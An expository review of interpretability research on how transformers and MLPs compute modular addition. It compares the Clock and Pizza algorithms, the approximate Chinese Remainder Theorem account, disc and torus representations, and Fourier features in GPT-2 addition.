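That calculation showed that the neurons double the angle, but not how so many irregular weights combine to do it. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) found a simple pattern in the weights of constant-attention transformers with the same modulus. Nearly every neuron has one main frequency. If a neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in direction θ, its largest contribution is to the answer at 2θ.

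Suppose a network has many such neurons, with their preferred directions spread evenly around the circle, and the midpoint is at 15 degrees. Neurons with preferred directions within 90 degrees of 15 switch on, and those closest to 15 respond most. Their preferred answers are symmetrical around 30 degrees, so the total support peaks there. Neurons with opposite preferred directions support the same answer, so it does not matter which end of the line the midpoint is on.

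With infinitely many neurons, the sum becomes an integral, the exact area under a curve:

∫ max(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), 0) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Here φ is a neuron's input phase, which runs once round the circle. The result is the Clock score, which the Pizza network then multiplies by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. A real network has finitely many neurons, so it estimates the area by adding up rectangles, one per neuron. The neuron's response and preferred answer set the rectangle's height, and the strength of its weights sets the width.

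In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the main frequencies were 12, 18, 21 and 22, and the rectangles missed the exact area by 3% to 5%. They also derived an upper limit on the error directly from the weights, without running the network on every question. That limit was between 48% and 70%, more than ten times the actual error, but an explanation that was wrong about what the MLP does would be unlikely to yield any limit below 100%.

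They then trained 150 more networks from other random starting points. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Those 100 networks had 358 main circles in total, and the error was below 10% for 295 of them. The integration account therefore describes most, but not all, networks of this design.

### What separates Model A from Model B

Zhong and colleagues turned the differences between their two models into measurements that a program could apply to any trained network.

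| Measurement | Model A, constant attention | Model B, ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

*Gradient symmetricity* compares the effects of small changes to the two inputs. A gradient is the direction of change in an embedding that raises a given score fastest. Zhong and colleagues computed the gradients for inputs a and b, measured how closely they agreed, and averaged the result over 100 random choices of a, b and the answer c. In the Pizza algorithm, only the sum of the two points matters, so moving either point has the same effect and the measure is 100%. In the Clock algorithm, the two gradients usually differ. When the inputs are 10 and 3, the score for the answer 1 rises fastest if the point for 10 moves outwards at 300 degrees and the point for 3 moves outwards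 at 90 degrees.

Model A's MLP receives little except the sum of the two embeddings, so its gradients would be nearly symmetrical whatever the MLP did next. The 99.37% is therefore evidence against the Clock algorithm but only weak evidence for Pizza in particular. For the exact Clock formula, the agreement between the two gradients is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs. Model B's 33.36% is far below Model A's value but still above zero, which suggests that Model B was not a pure Clock.

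*Distance irrelevance* measures how little the network's score for the right answer depends on the difference a − b between the inputs. It is the typical spread of that score among pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread among all pairs. In the Pizza formula, the difference completely determines the score, so the measure is 0. In the Clock formula, the right answer always has the same score, so any variation in a real Clock network comes from imperfections. If these are unrelated to the difference, the measure is close to 1. Zhong and colleagues report typical values of 0 to 0.4 for Pizza networks and 0.4 to 1 for Clock networks.

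When the two measures conflict, "The Clock and the Pizza" treats low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of Pizza and uses high gradient symmetricity to rule out Clock. It supports this with a short proof that any expression that treats the two inputs alike and only scales and adds their sines and cosines must contain the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). The factor therefore indicates that the network adds the points before doing anything else with them. By this definition, a network is a Pizza network if its scores show this pattern, whichever circuit it uses to double the angle. However, distance irrelevance is a ratio, so it does not measure how large the variation in the scores is.

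Zhong and colleagues also tested the two formulas against Model A's scores. After they isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99.2% or 99.3% of the variance in all the scores, and the Clock formula explained between 75.4% and 75.6%. The Clock formula's figure is this high because the two formulas are so alike that it would explain about four-fifths of the variance even in a perfect Pizza network. The roughly 1% of variance that the Pizza formula leaves unexplained is the better measure of how well it fits.

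This test removed the companion circles, and the result can reverse when nothing is removed. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the scores of their complete constant-attention network. The Clock formula had an R² of 0.98, meaning it accounted for 98% of the variance, while the Pizza formula had an R² of 0.86. To find out why, they split the neurons' response function, max(x, 0), into |x|/2 and x/2. The scores from the |x|/2 part alone fitted Pizza better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85 for Clock.

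Their explanation involves the same doubled frequencies as the companion circles. About 84% of neurons across their networks had a second, weaker wave at twice the main frequency. These waves add most to the right answer when the two inputs are nearly opposite, so they raise the score where the Pizza score is low. The total scores therefore depend much less on a − b and look more like Clock scores.

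Zhong and colleagues had found that the companions made almost no difference to Model A's accuracy, but the two results can both be right, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, while the fit depends on the size of every score. Zhong and colleagues also trained with a weight decay of 2, and Yip and colleagues with 0.01. If weight decay shrinks the companions, as conjectured, they should shrink less at the lower setting. Either way, a network can add points internally as a Pizza does and still produce scores that resemble a Clock's, so how it is classified may depend on which part of the network a researcher measures.

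### Attention rate, width and the boundary between the algorithms

Models A and B are the two ends of a scale. To train networks in between, Zhong and colleagues introduced an *attention rate*, α, which mixes the ordinary attention pattern M with a constant pattern J in which every entry is 1:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

A rate of 0 gives Model A's design and a rate of 1 gives Model B's. One experiment used one-layer transformers with embeddings of 128 entries, each with a randomly chosen rate. Another also varied the embedding width from 32 to 512 entries, and the number of neurons in the MLP grew in proportion.

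Most networks with circular embeddings had either low gradient symmetricity, which suggests Clock, or low distance irrelevance, which suggests Pizza. Pizza networks dominated at low attention rates and Clock networks at high ones, a change that Zhong and colleagues call a phase transition. They located the boundary with a statistical classifier, counting gradient symmetricity above 98% and distance irrelevance below 0.6 as signs of Pizza. The boundary was nearly a straight line, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn Clock.

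"The Clock and the Pizza" explains the boundary between the two algorithms by the different parts of the network they use. Clock relies on attention to multiply, while Pizza needs only sums and absolute values. Widening the network gives the MLP longer lists of numbers, but each attention weight remains a single number, so wider networks tend to favour Pizza. This explanation fits the boundary, but the fit is not a separate test of the cause.

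This leads to the prediction that a wide enough network should sometimes learn Pizza even with fully ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with a width of 1,024 and ordinary attention (an attention rate of 1). After several attempts, they got a circular network with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, well within the Pizza range. Ordinary attention therefore allows a network to learn Clock but doesn't guarantee that it will. They also saw a Pizza-like pattern early in the training of a network with ordinary attention, which gradually disappeared as training continued.

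Some networks fell between the two groups. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these are hybrids, in which some circles work as Clocks and others as Pizzas. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed may have been a similar mix, since attention formed products at only two of its five frequencies and the MLP handled the other three.

The overall pattern reappeared when Zhong and colleagues changed small details of the design by adding an equals sign to the input, giving the first and second numbers separate embeddings, or replacing the neurons' sharply bent activation function with a smooth one.

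### The networks without circles

The distinction between Clock and Pizza applies only to networks with circular embeddings, which were a minority. Zhong and colleagues counted an embedding as circular if its first four principal components were almost pure waves, scoring at least 99.5% on average. Of the one-layer transformers that answered every unseen question correctly, 34.31% met this standard. The share was 9.95% with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four.

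In the other networks, the numbers lay along a line or on a looping three-dimensional path that resembled a Lissajous curve, the figure made by plotting waves of different frequencies against one another. Zhong and colleagues left these networks' algorithms for later work. The two measures still placed some of the networks in the Pizza range, but it was less clear what that meant without circles.

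A network can fail the test for circles even if its embedding is made entirely of waves. The test requires each principal component to contain a single frequency, but principal component analysis can blend two frequencies of about equal strength, which may produce a Lissajous-like path. The non-circular networks had not yet been shown to fit the Clock or Pizza description, but without closer analysis they cannot be counted as using additional algorithms.

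Some evidence links the shape of an embedding to how well a network has learned. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that embeddings trained on modular addition tend to form either circles or grids. Across a range of weight-decay settings, networks with circles had consistently higher accuracy on unseen questions than those without. Among the networks without circles, accuracy was lower when the grid had more imperfections. This relationship cannot explain the non-circular networks of Zhong and colleagues, however, because they kept only networks with perfect accuracy.

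### Design or chance

Zhong and colleagues conclude that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights can lead it to learn a different algorithm. The evidence for these two claims is not equally strong.

The effect of design is well supported. Changing the attention rate or the width moved networks across the boundary, and so did changing how the two embeddings were combined, which doesn't involve attention. Zhong and colleagues compared simple networks that added the embeddings before the first hidden layer with others that placed them side by side, so that each neuron had separate weights for a and b. The side-by-side networks had much higher distance irrelevance and were less often circular.

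*Interpreting Modular Addition in MLPs* suggests a reason. It analyzes a similar network, with 100 neurons and a modulus of 113, in which each neuron responded to a wave in a plus a wave in b, usually with different phases. Each neuron's output phase was close to the sum of its two input phases. When the input phases differ, the waves cancel for different pairs of numbers in each neuron, so no single difference between the inputs disables all the neurons at once. A network can thus avoid the Pizza algorithm's characteristic weakness without attention. High distance irrelevance therefore does not prove that a network multiplies through attention, as Clock does in the account of Zhong and colleagues.

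The effect of chance is harder to judge from the main experiments. Each network had its own randomly chosen attention rate and starting weights, so either could produce a mixture of Clock and Pizza networks near the boundary. The wide transformers give better evidence, because getting a circular Pizza network took several attempts with the same settings. But Zhong and colleagues do not report how often the other attempts produced a Clock.

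Experiments that keep the network design fixed have mostly found smaller differences. The 151 networks of Yip and colleagues differed in their frequencies and in how closely their neurons followed the integration pattern, but most shared the same basic procedure. *Grokking Can Be Steered* used a network with two hidden layers that received its inputs side by side, and varied both the starting weights and the rule for updating them. All the update rules that led to generalisation produced the same wave-based computation, and none produced Pizza. The trained networks differed instead in the effective number of neurons they used, which in Marr's terms is a difference in implementation rather than algorithm. This number ranged from about 154 to 254 out of 256 when the experimenters changed only how training distributed its corrections among neurons.

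Across many training runs, networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention separate less cleanly than Models A and B suggest. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) recomputed both measures for many trained networks, using every combination of a, b and c for gradient symmetricity instead of a random sample of 100. Networks with ordinary attention varied widely and overlapped with constant-attention networks on both measures, though less on gradient symmetricity. The paper also argues that the two designs implement the same algorithm, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) had argued earlier that year.

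## The argument that Clock and Pizza are one algorithm

According to the universality hypothesis, networks trained on similar tasks arrive at similar internal solutions. If that is true, explaining one network helps to explain many others. Clock and Pizza looked like a counterexample, because networks with nearly identical designs had apparently learned two different algorithms for the same task. In 2025, two papers with overlapping authors disputed this. In May, McCracken and colleagues argued that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out one more general procedure. In December, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise in practice.

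### Neurons that carry one wave

The May argument starts with single neurons. McCracken and colleagues model a neuron in the first MLP layer as a *simple neuron*. Before it applies its response function, it receives one wave in a plus one wave in b, at the same frequency k:

cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t))

Here s and t are the inputs that activate the neuron most. Its weight for each answer c is proportional to cos(w(c − s − t)). A neuron with s = 20 and t = 7 therefore responds most strongly to 20 + 7, and its largest weight is for the answer 27.

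Neurons with different frequencies look different when plotted, but relabelling the inputs removes the difference. One group of neurons in Zhong and colleagues' Model A has frequency 15, which traces the same circle as frequency 44 in the opposite direction. Since 15 × 4 = 60, which is one more than the modulus of 59, adding 4 to an input moves its point one place round the circle. Plotting the inputs in the order 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on therefore turns a jagged pattern into a smooth wave with frequency 1.

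McCracken and colleagues call this remapping. The step size is the number d for which k × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the modulus. If the frequency shares a factor with the modulus, they first divide both by that factor. After remapping, sample neurons from an MLP, Model A and Model B looked much the same.

### Exact and approximate remainders

The general procedure is named after the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a modular sum into smaller ones when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor. Take 60 + 41 with a modulus of 91, which is 7 × 13. The ordinary sum is 101, so the answer is 10.

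Working modulo 7, the inputs leave remainders of 4 and 6, which add up to 10 and leave 3. Working modulo 13, they leave 8 and 2, which add up to 10. The answer must therefore be on both of these lists:

- remainder 3 modulo 7: 3, 10, 17, 24, 31, 38, 45, 52, 59, 66, 73, 80, 87
- remainder 10 modulo 13: 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75, 88

Only 10 is on both lists, and by the theorem there is always exactly one such number. Each list is a *coset*, a set of numbers that all leave the same remainder.

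Waves can do the same job. With modulus 91, a wave of frequency 13 repeats every 7 numbers, so it gives every number on the first list the same score. A wave of frequency 7 repeats every 13 numbers and does the same for the second list. Adding the two waves gives 10 a score of 2. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 24 and 87, score 1.885 because they are on the first list and only one away from a number on the second.

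A prime modulus has no such factors, so its waves never repeat exactly, but they can come close. With modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 has the same value at every multiple of 6. With modulus 67, a wave of the same frequency is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.982 at 12. McCracken and colleagues call a run of numbers with nearly equal values an *approximate coset*. It consists of a number c and the numbers reached from c by taking some number of steps of size d in either direction.

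Their *approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem* is a template for an algorithm. A network picks a few frequencies, uses neurons at each frequency to favour an approximate coset that contains the answer, and adds up the support for each answer. The frequencies do not need to match the factors of the modulus. One of their MLPs, trained with modulus 91, relied mainly on frequencies 35, 25 and 8, of which only 35 shares a factor with 91. For 60 + 41, the three waves with equal weights give the correct answer, 10, a score of 3, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 54 and 57, a score of 2.41.

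### Why a few frequencies are enough

At a randomly chosen frequency, about a quarter of the wrong answers land within 45 degrees of the right one. At a second frequency, about a quarter of those are again within 45 degrees. After m frequencies, the share of wrong answers that were within 45 degrees at every frequency is roughly (1/4)ᵐ. With modulus 91 and four frequencies, the expected number of such answers is 0.35. Each extra frequency allows the modulus to be four times larger, so the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus.

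McCracken and colleagues derive a more precise condition. Suppose a network adds m waves of equal strength with random frequencies. The right answer then beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > [2 ln P − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.156, this simplifies to m > ln P. With a modulus of P = 91, ln P is about 4.5, so five random frequencies give at least an even chance of a gap above 0.78. The derivation approximates cosines and volumes, so the formula is better read as an estimate than a strict guarantee.

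The count is similar to that of the exact theorem, since a number P has at most log₂ P prime factors. The similarity is weaker when the modulus is prime, because its only prime factor is itself.

### Tests across sizes and designs

McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in both kinds of transformer for moduli from 7 to 4,013, and in MLPs for moduli from 3 to 4,999. The moduli included primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. Logarithmic curves fitted the counts closely in all three designs.

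Shallow MLPs without an embedding were an exception. Their neurons together used every available frequency, about half as many as the modulus. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer cut the number to a handful, so limited space in a shared embedding cannot fully explain why some networks use few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know the cause.

They tested the simple-neuron model by replacing neurons with fitted waves and measuring accuracy again. The networks had one to four layers, with ten networks for each combination of learning rate and weight decay. A combination passed only if all ten networks still answered every test question correctly, and most combinations passed. Separate waves in a and b were enough for every MLP layer and for the first transformer layer, but later transformer layers also needed waves in a + b.

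Some neurons fitted less well. Narrow networks often had neurons with a weaker second frequency, but these neurons became rarer as the layers widened. About a quarter of runs with modulus 91 also contained neurons that combined several multiples of one frequency. In the one network where McCracken and colleagues deleted groups of these neurons, accuracy hardly changed.

The evidence that networks favour exact cosets is mixed. Among 5,000 networks with modulus 66, all the designs favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets, and frequencies 22 and 33 required fewer neurons. But across 100,000 random starting points for MLPs, every frequency was about equally common, with both modulus 91 and the prime modulus 89. The second result led McCracken and colleagues to the approximate version of the theorem.

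Networks can use the exact version when given the right waves. In *Prime Fourier Embeddings* (2026), networks received waves for the eight primes from 3 to 23 and learned addition with moduli such as 15, 77 and 385. Removing the waves for a prime that divides the modulus lowered accuracy by 29 to 88 percentage points. When the range of inputs was large enough, removing the waves for any other prime made no detectable difference in 77% of the configurations.

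### A disc and a torus

After analyzing single neurons, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied groups of neurons that share a frequency. For each pair of inputs, the total each neuron in a group receives is one coordinate of a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The points for all the pairs form a shape. Their theorem derives that shape from the neurons' phases.

Suppose each neuron has the same phase φ for both inputs. Its total is then

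cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

The phase differs from neuron to neuron, but the two quantities in brackets are the same for every neuron. A group of any size therefore holds only two independent numbers, the coordinates of the sum of the two points. The possible sums form a filled disc, the same shape the Pizza algorithm uses.

If the phases for a and b are independent, the total depends separately on cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These four numbers specify one point on each of two circles, and all such pairs of points together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

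Adding the two circles' coordinates flattens the torus into the disc, so the disc is a projection of the torus. The projection loses information because it sends all pairs of opposite numbers, which are separate points on the torus, to the centre of the disc.

In trained networks, the phases for a and b are rarely exactly equal. When they differ, the theorem gives a four-dimensional shape, although it may be almost a flat disc. If the phases differ by about 11 degrees, in varying directions, only 1% of the variance lies outside the disc. With modulus 59, 11 degrees is a little under two places on the circle.

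In a pure Clock, all the pairs would trace out a circle rather than either of these shapes, because the MLP would receive a point that depends only on a + b. The theorem rules this out by assuming simple neurons, which contain no products of waves in a and b. Measurements are needed to determine whether trained networks form such products.

### The published Clock model

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Models A and B, Zhong and colleagues' examples of Pizza and Clock, and compared them with two networks without attention. One of these adds the embeddings of a and b, and the other places them side by side. In each of the four networks, they applied principal component analysis to a group of neurons that share a frequency.

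In Model A, Model B and the network that adds its embeddings, two components accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the plots showed a disc. In the side-by-side network, four components each accounted for about 25%, as expected for a torus.

Model B's group also became less active as a and b moved apart, and Zhong and colleagues had treated dependence on a − b as the mark of a Pizza. This pattern is strong evidence that Model B, the textbook example of a Clock, contains a Pizza-like disc. However, the plots cover only one frequency per network, and Model B scored 0.85 on distance irrelevance, well within the Clock range. All the frequencies contribute to the final scores used in that measure, so Model B's other frequencies could work differently or compensate for the one plotted.

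### Comparing hundreds of networks

To find out whether the examples were typical, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks with one hidden layer for each of the four designs, or 2,812 in all. The main text can be read as giving 703 as the total, but two appendices show that it is the number per design. For each neuron, they recorded the pair of inputs that activated it most. For a neuron with equal phases, this is a pair with a = b.

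Neurons in both kinds of transformer peaked close to the line a = b, while the peaks in the side-by-side networks were widely spread. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the designs using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The table also gives the distances for the two older measures. Each column has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a column.

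| Designs compared | Neurons' peak inputs | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Added embeddings and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Side by side and ordinary attention | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| Side by side and constant attention | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
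| Added embeddings and side by side | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

In every column, the two transformers are closer to each other than any other pair of designs. The difference between their peak inputs is still statistically significant, but this does not mean it is large, because each test compared 20,000 sampled points per design, enough to detect a very small difference. The two transformer designs also used different learning rates and weight decay, so attention may not be the only cause of the remaining difference.

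The gap in gradient symmetricity is harder to dismiss. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the two transformers as very close under all the measures, but they call the gap of 0.775 a very strong difference. They suggest that both older measures detect whether a neuron's two phases are equal, since networks that add their embeddings and networks that place them side by side score at opposite extremes. Gradient symmetricity also falls when a network multiplies waves. Peak inputs describe each neuron with only one pair of numbers, so they reveal little about this multiplication.

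The same appendix concludes that both transformers are far from vector addition, but the main text presents them as nearly the same as the networks that add their embeddings. One likely reason for the conflict is that adding embeddings forces a neuron's phases to be exactly equal. Transformers allow small deviations, which can produce a large difference under a sensitive distance measure.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 100 networks of each kind, with one to three layers, and compared shapes by their Betti numbers, which count connected pieces, loops and enclosed hollows, in that order. These numbers are (1, 0, 0) for a disc, (1, 1, 0) for a circle and (1, 2, 1) for a torus. In the first layer, both transformers and the networks that add their embeddings mostly had discs, and the side-by-side networks had tori. Later layers contained discs or circles, and the final scores approximated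 a circle. The software classified some scores as discs, but in every case the researchers checked by hand, it had missed a small hole.

A pure Clock would have shown a circle in the first layer, so these counts are good evidence that pure Clocks are rare among the designs tested. But Betti numbers don't measure size or proportion, so they cannot rule out a modest contribution from products.

### What "the same algorithm" means

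The two papers establish different senses in which Clock and Pizza are the same. McCracken and colleagues compare their template to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of connections level by level, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They accept that Clock and Pizza circuits may compute a network's features in very different ways, but claim that both fit one template, which uses waves at a few frequencies and adds up the support for each answer.

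That claim has good support, but the template is easy to satisfy. McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons in the first layer respond only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that any sinusoidal function would satisfy the theorem, so finding approximate cosets adds little once sinusoidal neurons have been found. The square waves that Swaroop reported would also fit, since each is positive on one stretch of the remapped circle. Swaroop proved that idealised networks built from square waves, with independent phases for a and b, almost surely reach perfect accuracy as their width grows. Square-wave neurons are not simple neurons, however, because a square wave also contains odd multiples of its main frequency.

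The template still excludes some ways of computing the same function, such as memorising the whole addition table. McCracken and colleagues place their template at Marr's computational level, but it seems to belong between that level and the algorithmic one, because it specifies part of the method as well as the result.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a claim about intermediate steps. They propose that all four designs carry out one map from a torus to a circle:

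(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃).

If the four inputs are the cosines and sines of the two angles, this map is the pair of angle-sum identities. But any network that represents its input numbers as points on circles and ends with the right answer on a circle has to compute this map, so sharing it does not show that two networks take the same steps.

The measurements of intermediate steps are more informative, and they still show a division between networks, but in a different place. Both kinds of transformer mostly merge their inputs into a disc, while side-by-side networks keep them apart on a torus. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* likewise reports that the phases for the two input positions are independent in its two-layer networks. Unlike torus networks, disc networks share the Pizza algorithm's weakness with opposite numbers.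 Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the disc as a simpler member of the torus family, but someone interested in where a network is least reliable could reasonably count two algorithms.

### Products of waves

The Clock multiplies waves before the MLP, so it would leave second-order terms such as cos(w(a + b)) in the totals that the first layer receives. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found such terms, mixed with simple waves of the same frequency, in some neurons of transformers with ordinary attention, and concluded that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, attention likewise formed only some of the products. Ordinary attention therefore seems to add a partial Clock to a mostly Pizza-like first layer.

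In deeper transformers, second-order terms are common after the first layer. The first MLP layer can create these terms when it applies its response function, so their presence does not support the original account of the Clock. It does show that the simple-neuron model describes only the start of a transformer's computation. Later layers can, like a Clock, work with a sum that the network has already computed.

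McCracken and colleagues also found first-order waves in the deeper layers. Deeper networks used fewer frequencies but had lower loss and wider gaps between right and wrong answers. They suggest that the later layers correct the first layer's errors by repeating its calculation, but they have not proved this.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that comes much closer to a full Clock. It is a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise. The letters A to W stood for 0 to 22. The model received images of two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. In the simplest version, each letter had one fixed image and the model was a single-layer transformer.

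Both the attention weights and the information that attention copied contained waves at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. Products such as cos(wa)sin(wb) dominated the totals entering the MLP's response function, and single waves had largely disappeared. When Kim and colleagues projected these totals onto directions associated with the output image, the products combined as they do in the angle-sum identities, with the same pairings and signs. Training can therefore lead attention to do the multiplication that the Clock requires. The claim that Clocks do not occur naturally is too strong for neural networks in general, although it may be nearly right for the transformers that Zhong and colleagues studied.

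### Embeddings without circles

Most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained did not have circular embeddings. McCracken and colleagues say they have answered all the open questions about these networks. In one network with modulus 91, they took a Fourier transform of each principal component. Plotting two components with the same frequency gave a circle. The non-circular shapes were Lissajous curves, which came from plotting two waves of different frequencies against each other.

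This explains the looping curves well, but it does not show that every non-circular embedding has the same origin. Zhong and colleagues also reported embeddings with the numbers arranged along a line. McCracken and colleagues' example might even have passed Zhong and colleagues' test for circles, since each of its components has one clear frequency. The theorem of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues does not show a common origin either, because it assumes simple neurons.

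Another difficult case is the very small transformer studied in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026), which had 11,856 parameters and only 16 entries per embedding, and had already been trained on ordinary text. Ootani trained 42 copies to add modulo 7 and another 42 to add modulo 10. Copies that generalised had more periodic scores, but this is partly true by definition because the right answers are themselves periodic. Their embeddings did not form the expected circle, and how strongly an embedding concentrated on one frequency was almost unrelated to accuracy. These results are a reason not to assume that the existing account covers every network, but they are not evidence of a third procedure, because the algorithm remains unidentified.

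### The dispute over other groups

Modular addition is an example of a mathematical group, a set whose elements combine under a few fixed rules. Rearrangements of a list form another group, since doing one rearrangement after another gives a third. As McCracken and colleagues recount the dispute, Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks solve all group tasks the same way, by representing each element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. For modular addition, this means combining rotations. In 2024, Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets.

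McCracken and colleagues favor the coset account and conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group. They also object that some embedding weights fall outside the range from −1 to 1, where all entries of a rotation matrix must lie. They propose instead that the weights are scaled projections of such matrices. Both accounts therefore describe the same waves for modular addition, and the disagreement is more substantial for rearrangements. McCracken and colleagues did not test the many groups between these two cases.

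### How far separate training runs agree

If universality holds, networks with the same design should also resemble each other when only their random starting weights differ. The 2026 evidence supports this for the general procedure but not for the details.

*Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) reports six new training runs of a transformer with the same settings as the main network of Nanda and colleagues. The frequencies changed from run to run, but the distribution of angle distortion in the network's representations recurred. According to the study, even a frequency shared by two runs should not be treated as the same learned object.

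Phases also vary. He and colleagues found them evenly spread, but McCracken and colleagues found an even spread only about half the time and could not identify why.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* found a correlation of only 0.446 between the final scores of networks with different starting weights. Correlations were similar, between 0.427 and 0.467, when the learning rule also differed. The sum of cosines accounted for just 57% of the variance in the standard networks' scores, yet it alone answered every unseen question correctly.

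A modest correlation is not by itself evidence of different algorithms. Two ideal networks that share no frequencies could both answer every question correctly, yet their scores would have zero correlation. The absence of Pizza in this study also does not count against the December argument, because the study's networks received their inputs side by side, which should produce a torus. The study defines "the same algorithm" broadly, as the shared use of waves to add angles.

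Whether a network learns to add can depend on rounding errors. Ootani trained 300 pairs of networks, giving both networks in each pair the same data and starting weights. Only the number of processor threads differed, which changes the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. In 49 pairs, one network reached 70% accuracy on unseen questions and the other did not. The overall success rate barely changed, with 74 successes under one setting and 81 under the other. A difference between two single runs, such as one of Model A and one of Model B, is therefore weak evidence about their designs.

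## Open language models described as waves, a helix and a collection of heuristics

Placing numbers on circles suits networks trained only on modular addition, because remainders repeat. For ordinary addition, a circle that repeats every ten numbers isn't enough to complete "36 + 59 =", because it puts 5, 15 and the correct answer, 95, in the same place. Researchers still found circles in several language models with public weights, along with a representation of each number's size. Another team examined nearly the same models and described their addition as a collection of simple rules rather than a single algorithm.

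Waves in language models are easier to describe by their period, the number of steps a wave takes to repeat. Faster waves have shorter periods.

### Approximate size and exact remainders in GPT-2

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers. They fine-tuned it, training it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.74% of unseen questions correctly.

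Zhou and colleagues tracked how an answer forms with the logit lens, which applies the model's final unembedding to the state after an earlier layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the highest-scoring answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one. They also applied the method to the output of each attention and MLP layer separately. For 15 + 93, most MLP layers gave higher scores to numbers close to 108. The MLP in layer 33 also gave higher scores to even numbers, and other layers gave higher scores to numbers with the same last digit as 108. Zhou and colleagues call selecting numbers by closeness "approximation" and selecting them by parity or last digit "classification".

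Slow waves suit approximation. A wave with a period of 520 forms a broad hump around 108 but barely separates 108 from 107, while one with a period of 2 separates them sharply but gives 108 and 8 the same score. The strongest fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. In this example, adding the five strongest waves of any speed was enough to give 108 the highest score.

Zhou and colleagues then removed either the slow waves or the fast waves (periods of 10.4 or less) from different parts of the model. The table gives the model's accuracy after each removal.

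| Layers filtered | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors fitted the proposed roles. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model was typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but got the last digit right. Its errors were smaller than 6 when fast waves were missing from attention instead.

Attention and MLP layers have more clearly separate roles in computing size than in computing remainders. Removing slow waves from attention made almost no difference, so the MLPs do nearly all the approximating. Removing fast waves from the MLPs also had little effect, but removing them from both kinds of layer did far more damage than removing them from attention alone. The MLPs must therefore carry information about remainders that can partly replace what attention supplies.

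### What pre-training contributes

When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights, it reached only 94.44% accuracy. It showed no strong fast waves and was often off by one, as a model that only approximates would be. The smaller GPT-2 reached 53.95% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when they gave it the number embeddings of a model pre-trained on ordinary text and kept them fixed. Pre-trained embeddings thus contain something that makes exact addition much easier to learn.

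Zhou and colleagues pointed to the embeddings' periodic structure, but a peak in a Fourier transform is weak evidence that a model can use a wave. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in simple word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They also tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85 for remainders modulo 10. An LSTM, an older kind of network, did no better than chance, even though its period-10 wave was stronger.

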